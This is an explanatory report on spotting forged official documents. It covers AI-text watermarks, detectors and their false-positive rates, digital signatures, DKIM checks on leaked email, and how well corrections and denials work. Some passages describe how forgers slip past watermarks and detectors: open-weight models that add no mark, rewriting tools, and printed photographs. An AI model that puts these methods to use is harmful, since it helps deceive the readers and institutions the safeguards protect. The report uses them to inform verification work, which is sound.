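| Wrong issuing office | Only where the procedure is public | Knowledge of how the institution works |
| A reference number that belongs to another letter | No | The office's register |
| A meeting or decision that never happened | No | Internal records, or people who would have been there |

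As models improve, outsiders will probably catch fewer forgeries by examining the document itself, and will depend more on what the institution named on it is willing to confirm.

### How a text watermark works

Checking whether AI wrote a text is easiest if the model's developer has marked its output. One well-known method is the green-list watermark, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland proposed in 2023. It works as follows:

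1. Before the model chooses each token, its software combines a secret key with the previous token. It uses the result to divide the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. The green list contains a fixed share of the vocabulary, γ.
2. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens, so the model chooses them more often when several words would fit.
3. Later, someone who has the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens, *g*, among the total number of tokens, *T*.

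Text without the watermark should contain about γ*T* green tokens by chance. The test measures how far the real count is above that, in standard deviations:

**z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))**

Suppose a memo has 200 tokens and half the vocabulary is green for each token, so γ = 0.5. Chance would give about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07. If the memo has 120 green tokens, z = 20 ÷ 7.07 = 2.83. About 3 in 1,000 unmarked memos would score that high, which is too many to justify accusing anyone of using AI, let alone of forgery. A stricter threshold of z = 4 would wrongly flag only about 3 in 100,000, but the memo would need 129 green tokens to reach it.

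Longer documents are easier to test. A 400-token memo with the same 60% share of green tokens has 240 of them, 40 more than expected by chance. The standard deviation is 10, so z is 4. If a forger then rewrites half the memo by hand, only about 50% of the tokens in that half will be green. The total drops to about 220 and z to 2, well below the threshold.

Official memos are difficult to watermark because they are short and leave the model few choices of wording. After "Department of Homeland", the next word has to be "Security", whether or not the watermark favors it. The watermark depends on the words where the model could have chosen something else.

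### SynthID, and where marks go missing

Google DeepMind's SynthID watermarks both text and images. When several words would fit, such as "grey" and "overcast" in a sentence about the weather, a language model normally picks one using a random number. SynthID-Text, the text version, instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. Over many texts, "grey" appears as often as it would without the watermark, but someone with the key can test whether the word choices in a single text match it.

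Claude now uses a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic says the mark is weaker in short or factual passages, and that light editing probably won't remove it completely but replacing every word will. The test also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

SynthID's image version hides a pattern in the pixels. A forger can avoid this watermark by typing a memo in a word processor, printing it and photographing the page, because no image model is involved. If an image model did draw the page, photographing a printout may weaken or destroy the pattern. A text watermark is in the words, so it survives printing, but someone has to transcribe the page accurately to test for it.

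A forger can also avoid watermarks by using an open-weight model. The software that runs the model adds the watermark as it chooses each word, and a forger who runs a downloaded copy can usually leave that step out.

Few people can check a document for a watermark, even when it has one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for models going back to Opus 3, though in six older models the mark may be unreliable if users change the settings that control word choice. The company restricts its text detector to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and police. The detector finds only Claude's watermark, so a fact-checker who finds nothing would have to ask other developers too. Companies' watermark detectors must work together from 2 February 2027, according to the trade site PPC Land.

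### What the law requires

Companies are adding these marks largely because of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026 it has required developers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. Authorities began enforcing the Act that day, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The law firm Reed Smith says that developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, and that nobody has to mark output from before August.

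The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act, generally calls for images to have both a watermark and signed metadata. Plain text can't carry metadata, so the code asks only for a watermark, and only in text of more than 200 tokens. That is roughly 150 words, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. The code accepts that the watermark may be less reliable at this length than in very long texts. Many one-page forgeries would be only just long enough to be covered.

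Article 50 also requires people who publish deepfakes, or certain AI-written text on matters of public interest, to label them. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that this duty had no transition period. Forgers will ignore it. The duty on developers is more useful against forgery, because a popular chatbot marks its output automatically and a careless forger will leave the mark in.

California's law took effect at almost the same time, as Maxwell reported in *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026). The state revised it on 30 September through a bill, SB 1000, that took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the law now covers any generative AI system that the public can use in California, rather than only those with more than a million monthly users. Where technically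 feasible, developers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio that identifies the system and the time of creation, and offer a free tool for checking it.

These requirements do not cover text. California's law requires a mark in a fake memo drawn by an image model, but not in the same memo written as plain text by a chatbot. If a developer knows that an identifiable licensee has altered the developer's system so that it no longer complies, the developer must act within 72 hours, but it has no duty to look for such changes. This rule is therefore unlikely to affect an anonymous forger who uses a downloaded model.

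### Detectors that need no key

AI-text detectors such as Pangram and GPTZero look for patterns typical of AI writing, so they can work on text from models that add no watermark. They have become very accurate on text that a model wrote from beginning to end.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models on about 36,000 documents, including news, essays and fiction. The best general-purpose model matched Pangram with only a simple prompt and no web access. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the result does not favour the company's product. An independent check in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human and 200 AI texts. The true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.5% (3 ÷ 200), because the check included only 200 human texts.

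In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) tested the original abstracts of 642 academic papers and new abstracts that a model wrote for the same papers.

| Texts | Detector | AI-written texts caught | Original texts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed documents (Desai and colleagues) | Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0 of 9,687 |
| The same documents | Gemini 4 Carbon | 97% | 1 of 9,687 |
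| Summaries from 2013–2015 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram 3.2 | 97% | 0% |
| The same summaries | GPTZero | 84% | 0% |
| Summaries from 2023–2025 (Karr and colleagues) | Pangram 3.2 | 97% | 15% |
| The same summaries | GPTZero | 85% | 9% |

Some flags on recent summaries may be correct, since some of the human authors probably used AI. Nobody can tell how many did, so the false positive rate on current writing is uncertain. The same problem affects the recent news articles that Desai and colleagues tested. Frontier models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had classed as human.

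A detector's false positive rate also depends on which results count as a flag. Some detectors label a text "mixed" when they find signs of both human and AI writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very few false positives when only the label "AI" counted as a flag. For GPTZero, also counting "mixed" and low-confidence results made false positives about ten times as common.

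Detectors are weakest when someone has rewritten the text. When Karr and colleagues had a model improve the wording of the original summaries, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of them and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. They then ran all the AI versions through Undetectable AI, a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors, after which the detectors flagged at most 4%. A detector is therefore more likely to flag a genuine letter that an official polished with a chatbot than an AI-written forgery that has been through such a tool.

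None of these tests used government memos, so the results may not apply to them. The documents in the study by Desai and colleagues averaged 751 words, several times the length of many forged memos. Pangram flagged 27% of recent theology summaries but only 2% of those in chemistry, and texts with more long and academic words tended to score higher. Official prose also uses many long words, so detectors might flag it more often, but this needs testing.

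A false date might also mislead a general-purpose model. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before language models existed as proof that a human wrote the text. When it did this with AI-written versions of human ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. Desai and colleagues then replaced every year mentioned in 190 documents with 2026, which changed almost none of the strongest models' verdicts. That is reassuring, but a forger would do the opposite and put an old date on new text, as with the humanoid memo "from 1994".

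### What a flag means when forgeries are rare

If few of the documents it screens are forged, even an accurate detector can flag as many genuine documents as forged ones. Suppose a newsroom screens 10,000 documents, of which 100 are forged. If its detector flags 90% of the forgeries and 1% of the genuine documents, it will flag 90 forged documents and 99 genuine ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
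| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forged | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Of the 189 flagged documents, 90, or 48%, are forged. An editor who rejected all 189 would throw away 99 genuine documents. An unflagged document is very likely to be genuine, but so was any document before the newsroom used the detector.

The false positive rate matters most here. At a rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about one genuine document, and 99% of its flags would be correct. At 15%, it would wrongly flag 1,485 genuine documents, and fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct.

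The reliability of a detector's flags also depends on which documents are tested. Fact-checkers mostly look at documents that already seem suspicious. If half of those are forged, a detector with a 1% false positive rate is right about 99% of the time when it flags one. It is therefore more useful for examining a suspicious leak than for screening every document that arrives.

### The iPhone memo

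Lead Stories checked the supposed Homeland Security memo about iPhones with SynthID, which pointed to OpenAI's tools, and with the detectors Pangram, Sightengine and ZeroGPT. It described ZeroGPT's result as a 1% probability that the picture showed an authentic document. But an image detector can only measure signs of AI, so it can't show whether the Chicago office sent its staff such a memo.

Agreement between detectors is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that Pangram, Sightengine and ZeroGPT each wrongly flag 5% of genuine screenshots. All three will wrongly flag one genuine screenshot in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but one in 20 if they all make errors on the same screenshots. SynthID adds more evidence than a fourth detector of the same type would, because it checks for a watermark that a developer deliberately embedded.

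Lead Stories concluded, probably correctly, that the memo was not authentic. The main alternative is that a leaker redrew a genuine message to hide details that could identify them, and the detectors cannot rule that out.

Another clue is that the memo calls the iPhone feature "Live Listening" in one line and "Live Listen" in another, although a busy official could make that mistake too. A phone specialist could test the memo's claim that iPhones send transcripts of conversations to Apple. If the claim is false, the memo looks more suspicious, but offices sometimes circulate false security warnings in good faith. The memo is probably too short, at about 165 words, for a text watermark to help.

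### Genuine papers with traces of AI

South Africa published its Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for public comment on 10 April 2026. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it just over two weeks later, after an internal investigation confirmed that its bibliography contained fictitious references, according to WeeTracker's *AI-Generated Fake Citations In South Africa’s AI Policy Serve Major Blunder* (2026). Malatsi said that at least six of the 67 research papers the draft cited were probably invented by AI, according to Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026).

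The draft's invented references are strong evidence that someone used a language model without checking its output, but officials can do that as easily as forgers. Rest of World quoted Malatsi as explaining that AI-generated citations had gone in "without proper verification". If the draft had first appeared as an anonymous leak, many people would have wrongly taken the references as proof of forgery.

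The mistake was easy to miss in a quick check. If exactly six of the 67 references were invented, someone who looked up five at random would have had a 62% chance of picking only real ones. Looking up 20 would have cut that chance to 11%.

More genuine documents will carry traces of AI as watermarks spread. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own releases could give them an AI signature. Translation is more likely to leave one, because Claude chooses every word of a translation but changes only a few when it proofreads. If a ministry writes a statement in French and has Claude translate it, the English version may test positive for a watermark and the French one negative, though the ministry issued both.

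AI detection is a poor test for forgery, however accurate it becomes, because officials can also use AI to write genuine documents. Suppose a newsroom has 10,000 documents, of which 9,900 are genuine and 100 are forged, and that AI was used to write 20% of the genuine documents and 90 of the forgeries. A detector that identified AI writing perfectly would flag 1,980 genuine documents and 90 forged ones, so only about 4% of the flagged documents would be forged.

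## How a genuine document can be proved genuine

An institution can attach proof of origin to the documents it issues, so that others don't have to rely on looking for signs of forgery. The usual tool is a digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key approved exactly this file. Signatures suit public notices, which the issuer wants people to check, but they help much less with leaked documents.

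### How a digital signature works

Signing uses a pair of matching keys, which are very large numbers. An institution keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Suppose a ministry signs a PDF:

1. The ministry's software computes a hash of the file, a short number of fixed length that changes if anyone alters even one character.
2. The software combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and attaches it to the file.
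3. A reader's software computes the hash again from the file it received, then uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
4. The reader's software also checks a certificate, in which an organisation it already trusts vouches that the public key belongs to the ministry.

In RSA, a common signing method, the public key contains a number *n*, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent *e*. The private key is another exponent, *d*, which is easy to work out from the two primes but impractical to work out from a large *n* alone. If *h* is the hash and *s* the signature, then:

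**signing: s = h^d mod n**

**checking: s^e mod n = h**

Here "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. If the primes are 3 and 11, then *n* = 33, and *e* and *d* can be 3 and 7. If the hash is 4, the signature is the remainder of 4^7 = 16,384, which is 16. The reader computes 16^3 = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 and matches the hash. If someone edits the file and the hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4 and the check fails. Anyone can split 33 into its primes, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

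A forger can't sign with the ministry's key, but can easily create a new pair of keys and label them with the ministry's name. The signature would still pass the mathematical check, so a certificate is needed to show whose key it is. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, explains that certificates form a chain leading back to an authority on a trusted list (C2PA, 2025). Secure websites and signed PDFs rely on the same system, and the EU and Adobe each have a list. A forgery will still pass if someone steals the private key or tricks an authority into issuing a false certificate.

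A valid signature also doesn't show that a document is true. The NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), guidance from American, British, Canadian and Australian security agencies, says this explicitly about signed information attached to media. If South Africa's government had signed its draft AI policy, the signature would still have been valid despite the invented references.

### Seals, registers and codes

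A signature usually belongs to a person, who may change jobs. Under the EU's eIDAS regulation of 2014, an organisation can instead apply an electronic seal in its own name, using the same cryptography. If the seal is "qualified", which requires a certificate from a supervised provider, courts presume that the sealed data is intact and came from the organisation named, so anyone who disputes this has to bring evidence.

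PDF software can check a seal and display the result, but only if the reader has the original file. A seal in a picture of a document doesn't prove anything, and neither does a message saying the seal is valid, because both can be drawn.

Verification codes work on paper and in pictures too. Spanish public bodies print a code on many documents, and anyone can enter it on the issuing body's website to see the original. The reader should find that website independently, because a forger can print a web address or QR code that leads to an imitation. The fake Mississippi advisory had a QR code, and the scammers who posed as lawyers had built a false FBI site. A forger can also copy a working code from a genuine document, so the reader has to compare the document's text with the original.

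A public register allows the same check without a code. Searching New York's register of attorneys would have exposed the fake lawyers, whatever their membership card looked like. But registers and codes only cover what an institution chooses to make available, which rarely includes internal memos.

### Content credentials

C2PA develops Content Credentials, a signed record of who or what made a file and how it has changed since, stored inside the file. Version 2.4, the current standard, covers PDFs and common Office files as well as images, audio and video, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026).

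The guidance gives one example of government use, the US Defense Department's media site DVIDS, where visitors can inspect a picture's record. It also reports that by 14 May 2026, less than a year after testing began, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance tests and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. These figures show that tools exist, but not how many official documents carry credentials. DVIDS hosts military photographs and video, so its use of credentials is weak evidence that agencies are signing their memos. NSA guidance from January 2025 described credentials as most mature for images and least tested for text. If someone copies the words of a signed PDF into a social media post, the record is not copied with them.

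C2PA's checking tool labels a credential "valid" if nobody has altered it, and "trusted" if its signer is also on C2PA's list. Even a trusted credential may not show who issued a memo. If someone photographs a forged memo with a camera that signs its pictures, the credential accurately records that the camera took the photo.

Credentials may also be lost when a file is shared. LinkedIn and YouTube display them, and C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, but neither fact shows how often a platform keeps credentials when someone uploads a file. C2PA advises organisations to require suppliers to demonstrate, in the organisation's real workflow, that credentials survive from creation to publication.

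A screenshot doesn't preserve the proof that a document is genuine, because it is a new file with a different hash and without the original's signed record. The same is true of a photograph of a screen or a printed page.

C2PA's remedy is to add a hidden watermark and store a fingerprint, a number computed from how the content looks, so that software can find the record again from a copy. The NSA guidance cites experiments in which this worked on printed pictures. But C2PA acknowledges that people can remove or fake watermarks and that fingerprint matches are inexact. This is a particular problem for documents, because a memo with one changed figure looks almost identical to the original. A match would still help a reader who then compared the memo with the original.

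### When a missing signature is suspicious

C2PA tells people to be cautious with files whose credentials are missing or invalid. The NSA guidance says missing credentials should not automatically make media less trustworthy, because people may leave them out for privacy or technical reasons. The World Privacy Forum, which reviewed C2PA's system, points out that missing credentials can lower trust in a file.

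The right advice depends on what share of genuine documents are signed. Suppose a reader initially thinks a document is as likely to be forged as genuine, forgeries never have a valid signature, and a share *s* of the office's genuine documents do. The chance that an unsigned document is forged is then 1 ÷ (2 − *s*).

| Genuine documents with a signature | Chance that an unsigned one is forged |
| --- | --- |
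| 10% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 99% | 99% |

If an office signs only 10% of its genuine documents, a missing signature is very weak evidence of forgery. It becomes strong evidence only when nearly all genuine documents are signed, so signing some notices helps an office much less than signing all of them.

It also matters what share of documents still have their digital signatures when they reach the reader. If a ministry signs every memo but people leak the memos as photographs, almost none of the leaked copies will have one.

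### Email signatures and stolen mail

Leakers often have good reason not to hand over an original file. It may contain a recipient's name or other details that identify the leaker, and removing them invalidates its digital signature. A newsroom can check the original privately and publish a redacted copy, but readers then have to trust the newsroom's check.

The institution a document came from may refuse to confirm that it is genuine. When WikiLeaks published emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, a spokesman said the campaign was "not going to confirm the authenticity of stolen documents", according to Fortune (2016).

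Outsiders could check many of the emails anyway, because of an anti-spam system called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The sender's mail server hashes the message and most of its headers, such as the date and subject, and signs the result. It then adds the signature as another header, which readers don't normally see. The receiving server checks the signature with the public key of the sender's domain (the part of an address after the @), which it looks up in the internet's directory of names. The signature usually stays with the message in the mailbox, so anyone who steals the mail gets the signatures too.

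Donna Brazile, a senior Democrat, said that someone had doctored an email suggesting she had given Clinton's team a debate question in advance. In Errata Security's *Yes, we can validate the Wikileaks emails* (2016), Robert Graham downloaded the raw message and found that its signature from hillaryclinton.com was valid. The check failed when he added a line of text. He offered one bitcoin, then worth about $600, to anyone who could forge an email that passed.

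This is strong evidence that the campaign's mail server sent exactly that message. It doesn't identify who typed the message. If a message quotes an earlier email, the signature covers the quotation but doesn't prove that the quoted person wrote it.

The check also depends on nobody else having the private key. Levine (2016), in *How to prove Wikileaks' emails aren't altered*, tested a couple of the other messages, found their signatures valid and thought even a government would struggle to fake them. He also pointed out that the thieves had tricked Podesta into giving up his password, and that there was no evidence of a break-in at Gmail. In the same discussion, Callas (2016) accepted this but was still worried that signing keys had sat on exposed mail servers for years.

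The Daily Caller News Foundation tested nearly 23,000 of the Podesta emails for *Digital Security Test Shows Podesta Emails UNALTERED By Wikileaks*. About a quarter passed, a quarter failed, and half had no usable signature, so the test falls far short of supporting the headline. The foundation is a partisan outlet, but anyone with the emails and the right keys can repeat its check.

A failed check is weak evidence of tampering. The sender's domain may have changed its key, or a virus filter may have altered the formatting. Some of the failed messages were advertisements from the shoe shop Foot Locker, which a forger would have had little reason to edit.

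The same method could verify only part of a drive said to hold data from the laptop of Hunter Biden, Joe Biden's son. In The Washington Post's *2 experts used email headers to determine veracity* (2022), the cryptographer Matthew Green and the security specialist Jake Williams verified nearly 22,000 of about 129,000 emails, or 17%. They found no clear evidence of tampering, but people had handled the drive so badly that it was missing evidence needed to detect it. An email signature can't verify a photo that someone saved separately, and the drive also held photos, chat logs and other documents, 286,000 user files in all, according to a passage from the newspaper quoted in emptywheel's *What that Report Purportedly Authenticating the “Hunter Biden” “Laptop” Really Said* (2022).

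### Should old email stay provable?

Green thinks that outsiders should not be able to prove an email genuine. In *Ok Google*, a 2020 post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, he argues that DKIM has accidentally become a lifelong stamp of authenticity that customers never asked for. Mail servers need the signature only while a message is in transit, which takes a few hours or days at most. After that, it mainly benefits people who steal email, since a blackmailer can use it to prove that an embarrassing message is real.

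The cryptographer Matthew Green wants Google to change the DKIM keys it signs emails with every few weeks and publish the old private keys. Anyone could then forge a correctly signed email from the past, so a valid signature on a stolen email would prove very little. Changing the keys isn't enough, because people save the public ones. Google used a single key from 2012 to 2016, and in 2020 the security researcher Robert Graham could use a saved copy to verify a 2015 email said to come from Hunter Biden's laptop. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* describes a collection of a million public keys that people can use to check old leaks.

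Green also argues that keeping old keys secret may help forgers. If a spy agency has already stolen an old key, it can forge emails that everyone else will accept as proven genuine. Publishing the key would warn people not to trust those emails.

The case against publishing is that reporters use these signatures to establish facts that powerful people deny or won't discuss. Green's own examples include ProPublica, which checked emails that Donald Trump's lawyer Marc Kasowitz had allegedly sent to a critic, and the Associated Press, which checked leaked emails tying a Russian lawyer to Donald Trump Jr. Without the signatures, reporters would have had to rely more on sources whose honesty was in doubt.

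Green accepts that verification can be useful but argues that a system that rewards theft will eventually hurt innocent people too. He would limit cryptographic proof to people who choose to use it.

Publishing keys could also hurt a victim whose mail a thief has stolen and altered. While the key is secret, the victim can produce the original, which passes the signature check, and the altered version fails. Once the key is public, the thief can sign the altered version too. The victim can say that anyone could have written it, but can no longer use the signature to prove the original wording.

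Delaying publication of the keys would preserve some of the benefit to journalism. *DKIM Key Rotation Best Common Practices* (2019), from the industry group M3AAWG, recommends changing keys at least every six months. If providers published each key a year after retiring it, reporters could still check last month's emails, but a thief who broke into an account could not prove that ten years of old ones were genuine. A reporter could also register a message's hash with a public timestamping service before the key came out, to show later that the signature predated the key's release. Green acknowledges this loophole but considers the old mail in people's accounts more urgent.

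Some engineers have supported publishing old DKIM keys. A participant in a standards discussion described it as "a mechanism for plausible deniability" (Brandon, *DKIM key rotation best practice*, 2020). A tool released by diziet (*DKIM*, 2023) lets people who run their own mail servers change and publish keys automatically. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green propose a more thorough redesign, with signatures that outsiders can forge later without anyone having to publish old keys by hand.

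A planned successor to DKIM could create a new problem for leakers. *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, a November 2026 draft by Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana, would make each signature also cover the time of sending and the address the message went to. A leaked copy could then reveal the mailbox it came from, even if its owner was a hidden "bcc" recipient. Deleting the address to protect the source would make the signature fail.

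### Forged passages among genuine papers

Proving that part of a leak is genuine does little to prove that the rest is. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* (2017) compared stolen documents with versions published by CyberBerkut, a self-described pro-Russian hacker group.

The journalist David Satter, a critic of the Russian government, entered his password on a fake Google page on 7 October 2016. Fifteen days later CyberBerkut posted several documents from his email. Most showed no sign of changes, but someone had rewritten Satter's report on an investigative project at Radio Liberty, a US-funded broadcaster.

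The original listed 14 articles, all from Radio Liberty. The altered version listed 24 and removed references to the broadcaster, so that the project looked like a secret American scheme to pay for stories across many outlets. Most of the added articles were about corruption around Vladimir Putin, and several were by the opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Russian state media cited the document as evidence of an American plot to start a revolution.

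Nearly all the added articles were real, so a reporter who looked them up would have found them and might have taken this as confirmation. The false claim was that Satter's project had paid for them, and only the project's own records could disprove that.

CyberBerkut posted the report as screen captures, which removed any metadata. If the original email had a DKIM signature, publishing the complete message with the altered attachment would have exposed the change, because the signature covers attachments too.

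In 2015 CyberBerkut published altered papers from the Open Society Foundations, a grant-making organisation. Someone had added a row to a budget to make it look as if the foundations funded Navalny's anti-corruption group, but had put a dollar amount in the column for the approval date. In another document, "an" remained in front of the plural "news sites". A language model would easily catch both mistakes. Stronger evidence of the forgery came later, when a different website, DC Leaks, published the unaltered versions. The foundations then gave Citizen Lab the originals, which confirmed the changes.

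Victims often can't or won't release the originals, since these may be confidential. Navalny could deny receiving the money, but he could not produce the real budget because the altered papers belonged to other people.

Spot checks are a poor defence. If one file in a leak of 1,000 is forged and a newsroom authenticates 50 chosen at random, it has a 95% chance of missing the forgery. The 50 successes may also make editors more confident in the forged file. Forgers have a strong incentive to alter the document that makes the best story, so a newsroom should first authenticate the specific file and sentence it wants to publish.

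A CBS News report on the Biden laptop included the argument that so much personal material would be very hard to fabricate. The volume is a good reason to doubt that someone invented the whole collection, but it doesn't rule out a few added or altered files.

### How newsrooms check leaks without signatures

When a signature is missing, reporters look for confirmation from sources the leaker could not have controlled. The Washington Post compared emails about an office that Hunter Biden rented with Swedish government records, and checked financial messages against bank documents obtained by Senate investigators. It also checked with other people who had received some of the emails. A recipient's copy is especially valuable because a reporter can compare the wording, whereas a bank record may confirm a payment but not what an email said about it.

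Bloomberg News faced a harder case in 2025 with thousands of emails from the account of the late financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, many of them older than the widespread use of DKIM. Its reporters could verify about 45% of the messages from 2013 to 2022. The share was roughly 20% for 2013 and nearly two thirds for 2020.

*How Bloomberg reported on the Epstein emails* (Roush, 2025) describes how Bloomberg's reporters examined the hidden headers of the remaining emails. They looked for security methods that did not yet exist on a message's supposed date, and compared header formats with those each email provider used at the time. Some headers also recorded the results of checks that mail servers had made on delivery. Fewer than 1% of these results were failures, and a manual review of the failures found no foul play. Someone could have edited the headers, but keeping them consistent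 across two decades of email would have been difficult. The reporters also compared the emails' contents with public information and interviewed people involved.

Bloomberg asked four independent experts to review its methods, according to Bloomberg News (2025), whereas CBS's broadcast on the Killian memos referred to only one expert. Independent review is a useful safeguard when a team wants its story to be true, as long as the experts can see the evidence and the editors are willing to wait for them.

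Bloomberg found no meaningful evidence of fakery, but some emails were missing from the collection because someone had deleted them. Signatures on the remaining messages could not show what the deleted ones contained or whether they would have changed the meaning of the rest.

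## Denials, corrections and genuine documents dismissed as fake

Most readers can't repeat the checks that Bloomberg's reporters made, so they rely on what other people say about a disputed document. The institution it names can deny issuing it, a fact-checker can explain why it is false, and a platform can label or remove it. These responses reduce belief in forgeries, but officials can also falsely deny that an embarrassing document is genuine.

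### How much belief a correction removes

People who see a correction usually believe the false claim less. Maldita.es' *Fact-checking works* (2024) reports that debunking lowered belief by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Maldita.es is a fact-checking organisation and stands to benefit from this finding, but academic reviews also find a benefit from corrections. The report adds that the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens a false belief, comes from a 2010 experiment about Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that later research failed to replicate.

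Corrections rarely eliminate belief in a false claim. *Would I lie to you?* describes the continued influence effect, in which people who read a false claim and its correction still believe the claim more than people who never saw it. The effect is often larger when researchers ask indirect questions. For example, someone who accepts that a memo about a bribe is a forgery may still suspect the minister it names.

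Researchers disagree about how to measure this leftover belief. In 2023 Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín combined 75 studies of false claims about science and concluded that debunking them was, on average, unsuccessful, with an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure mixed two measures. The correction effect compares corrected people with people who saw only the false claim, while the persistence effect compares corrected people with people who never saw the claim.

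Suppose people who never saw a forged memo rate its claim 2 out of 5 for truth, people who saw only the memo rate it 3, and people who saw both the memo and a correction rate it 2.5. The correction and persistence effects are both 0.5. Chan and Albarracín counted persistence as negative, so the two would average to zero, even though the correction removed half the belief the memo had created.

In a published reply, Chan and Albarracín (2025) pointed out that only 28% of the experiments had measured both effects, so combining them used more data. They estimated the correction effect alone at 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.28 to 0.50. At that size, the average corrected person is less convinced than about 65% of people who saw only the false claim. They suspect that researchers avoid publishing studies in which corrections failed, so the true effect may be smaller.

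A correction might work better on a forged memo than on a false claim about vaccines, because few readers have an opinion about the memo before they see it. But many of those readers will never see the correction. If a fact-check reaches a fifth of the people who saw the forgery and halves belief among them, it reduces overall belief by only a tenth.

People with strong views are harder to persuade. In *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries*, fact-checks had the least effect on the third of participants who were most sceptical of vaccines, though the false claims did not detectably affect them either. The content of a correction probably matters too. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which fact-checks and alternative explanations modestly reduced conspiracy beliefs. A ministry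 that just calls a letter fake does not offer an alternative explanation, such as a fact-checker's finding that the letter came from a satire account.

### How long it lasts and who makes it

*Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but the effects largely faded within two weeks. Reminders about accuracy made the effects last significantly longer. One prompt correction may therefore be enough for a forgery that appears four days before an election, as the Zinoviev letter did, but a forgery that appears months earlier may need several.

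A correction can be more convincing when it comes from someone who would have gained from the false claim. In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, the political scientist Adam Berinsky describes testing corrections of the rumour that President Barack Obama's health-care reform would create "death panels". When a Republican politician, who might be expected to oppose the reform, said the rumour was false, both Republicans and Democrats became far more likely to reject it. People who saw this correction were still more likely to reject the rumour a week later, but the effect of a Democrat's correction had disappeared by then.

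A government's own denial of an embarrassing memo carries the least weight, because everyone expects it. If an opposition party examined the memo and declined to use it, that would be stronger evidence of forgery. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* distinguishes a source that might intend to deceive from one with a skewed perspective. An honest press officer could still pass on a colleague's false denial.

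The best source for a correction also depends on the country. In an online experiment in China, *Correcting Science Misinformation* found that people considered corrections more believable when they came from the government and had a formal tone. Those corrections were about science, so the result may not apply when a government denies something about itself.

Platforms can remove a forgery so that fewer people see it, but this does nothing for people who have already seen it. They can also label the forgery and leave it up, but labels can have side effects. *Assessing How Fact‐Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments* describes the "implied truth effect", in which labelling some false headlines makes the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. Labelling true headlines as verified countered this effect. Similarly, a ministry that publishes a list of known forgeries could make a new,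 unlisted forgery look more credible unless it also lists its genuine notices.

Labelling a forgery as AI-generated may do little to reduce belief in it, since labelling policy arguments that way did not make them less persuasive in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

### What an official denial is worth

An institution usually knows whether it issued a document that bears its name, but it has reason to deny embarrassing genuine documents as well as forgeries. Its denial is useful evidence only if it is much more likely to deny a forgery than a genuine document.

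Suppose two ministries each deny 95% of the forgeries that journalists ask about. The first denies 2% of its genuine leaked papers, and the second denies 60% of its own. A denial from the first ministry is 0.95 ÷ 0.02 = 47.5 times as likely if the paper is forged as if it is genuine. For the second ministry, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.6. A reader who initially thought the paper was equally likely to be forged or genuine should be about 98% sure it is forged after the first ministry's denial, but only 61% sure after the second's.

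Outsiders rarely know these percentages. They can only look at how often later evidence has contradicted the institution, and unexposed false denials make its record look better than it is.

A July 2026 dispute over Indian defence papers shows that a denial can be hard to check. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO) develops weapons for India's military. According to The Week's *Data breach at DRDO?* (2026), someone was offering 31 gigabytes of its data on the dark web for $8,000. The samples allegedly described the electronics of advanced missile guidance sensors. India's intelligence agencies had flagged the possible breach. The sample documents dated from 2020, but nobody had established when the data was taken.

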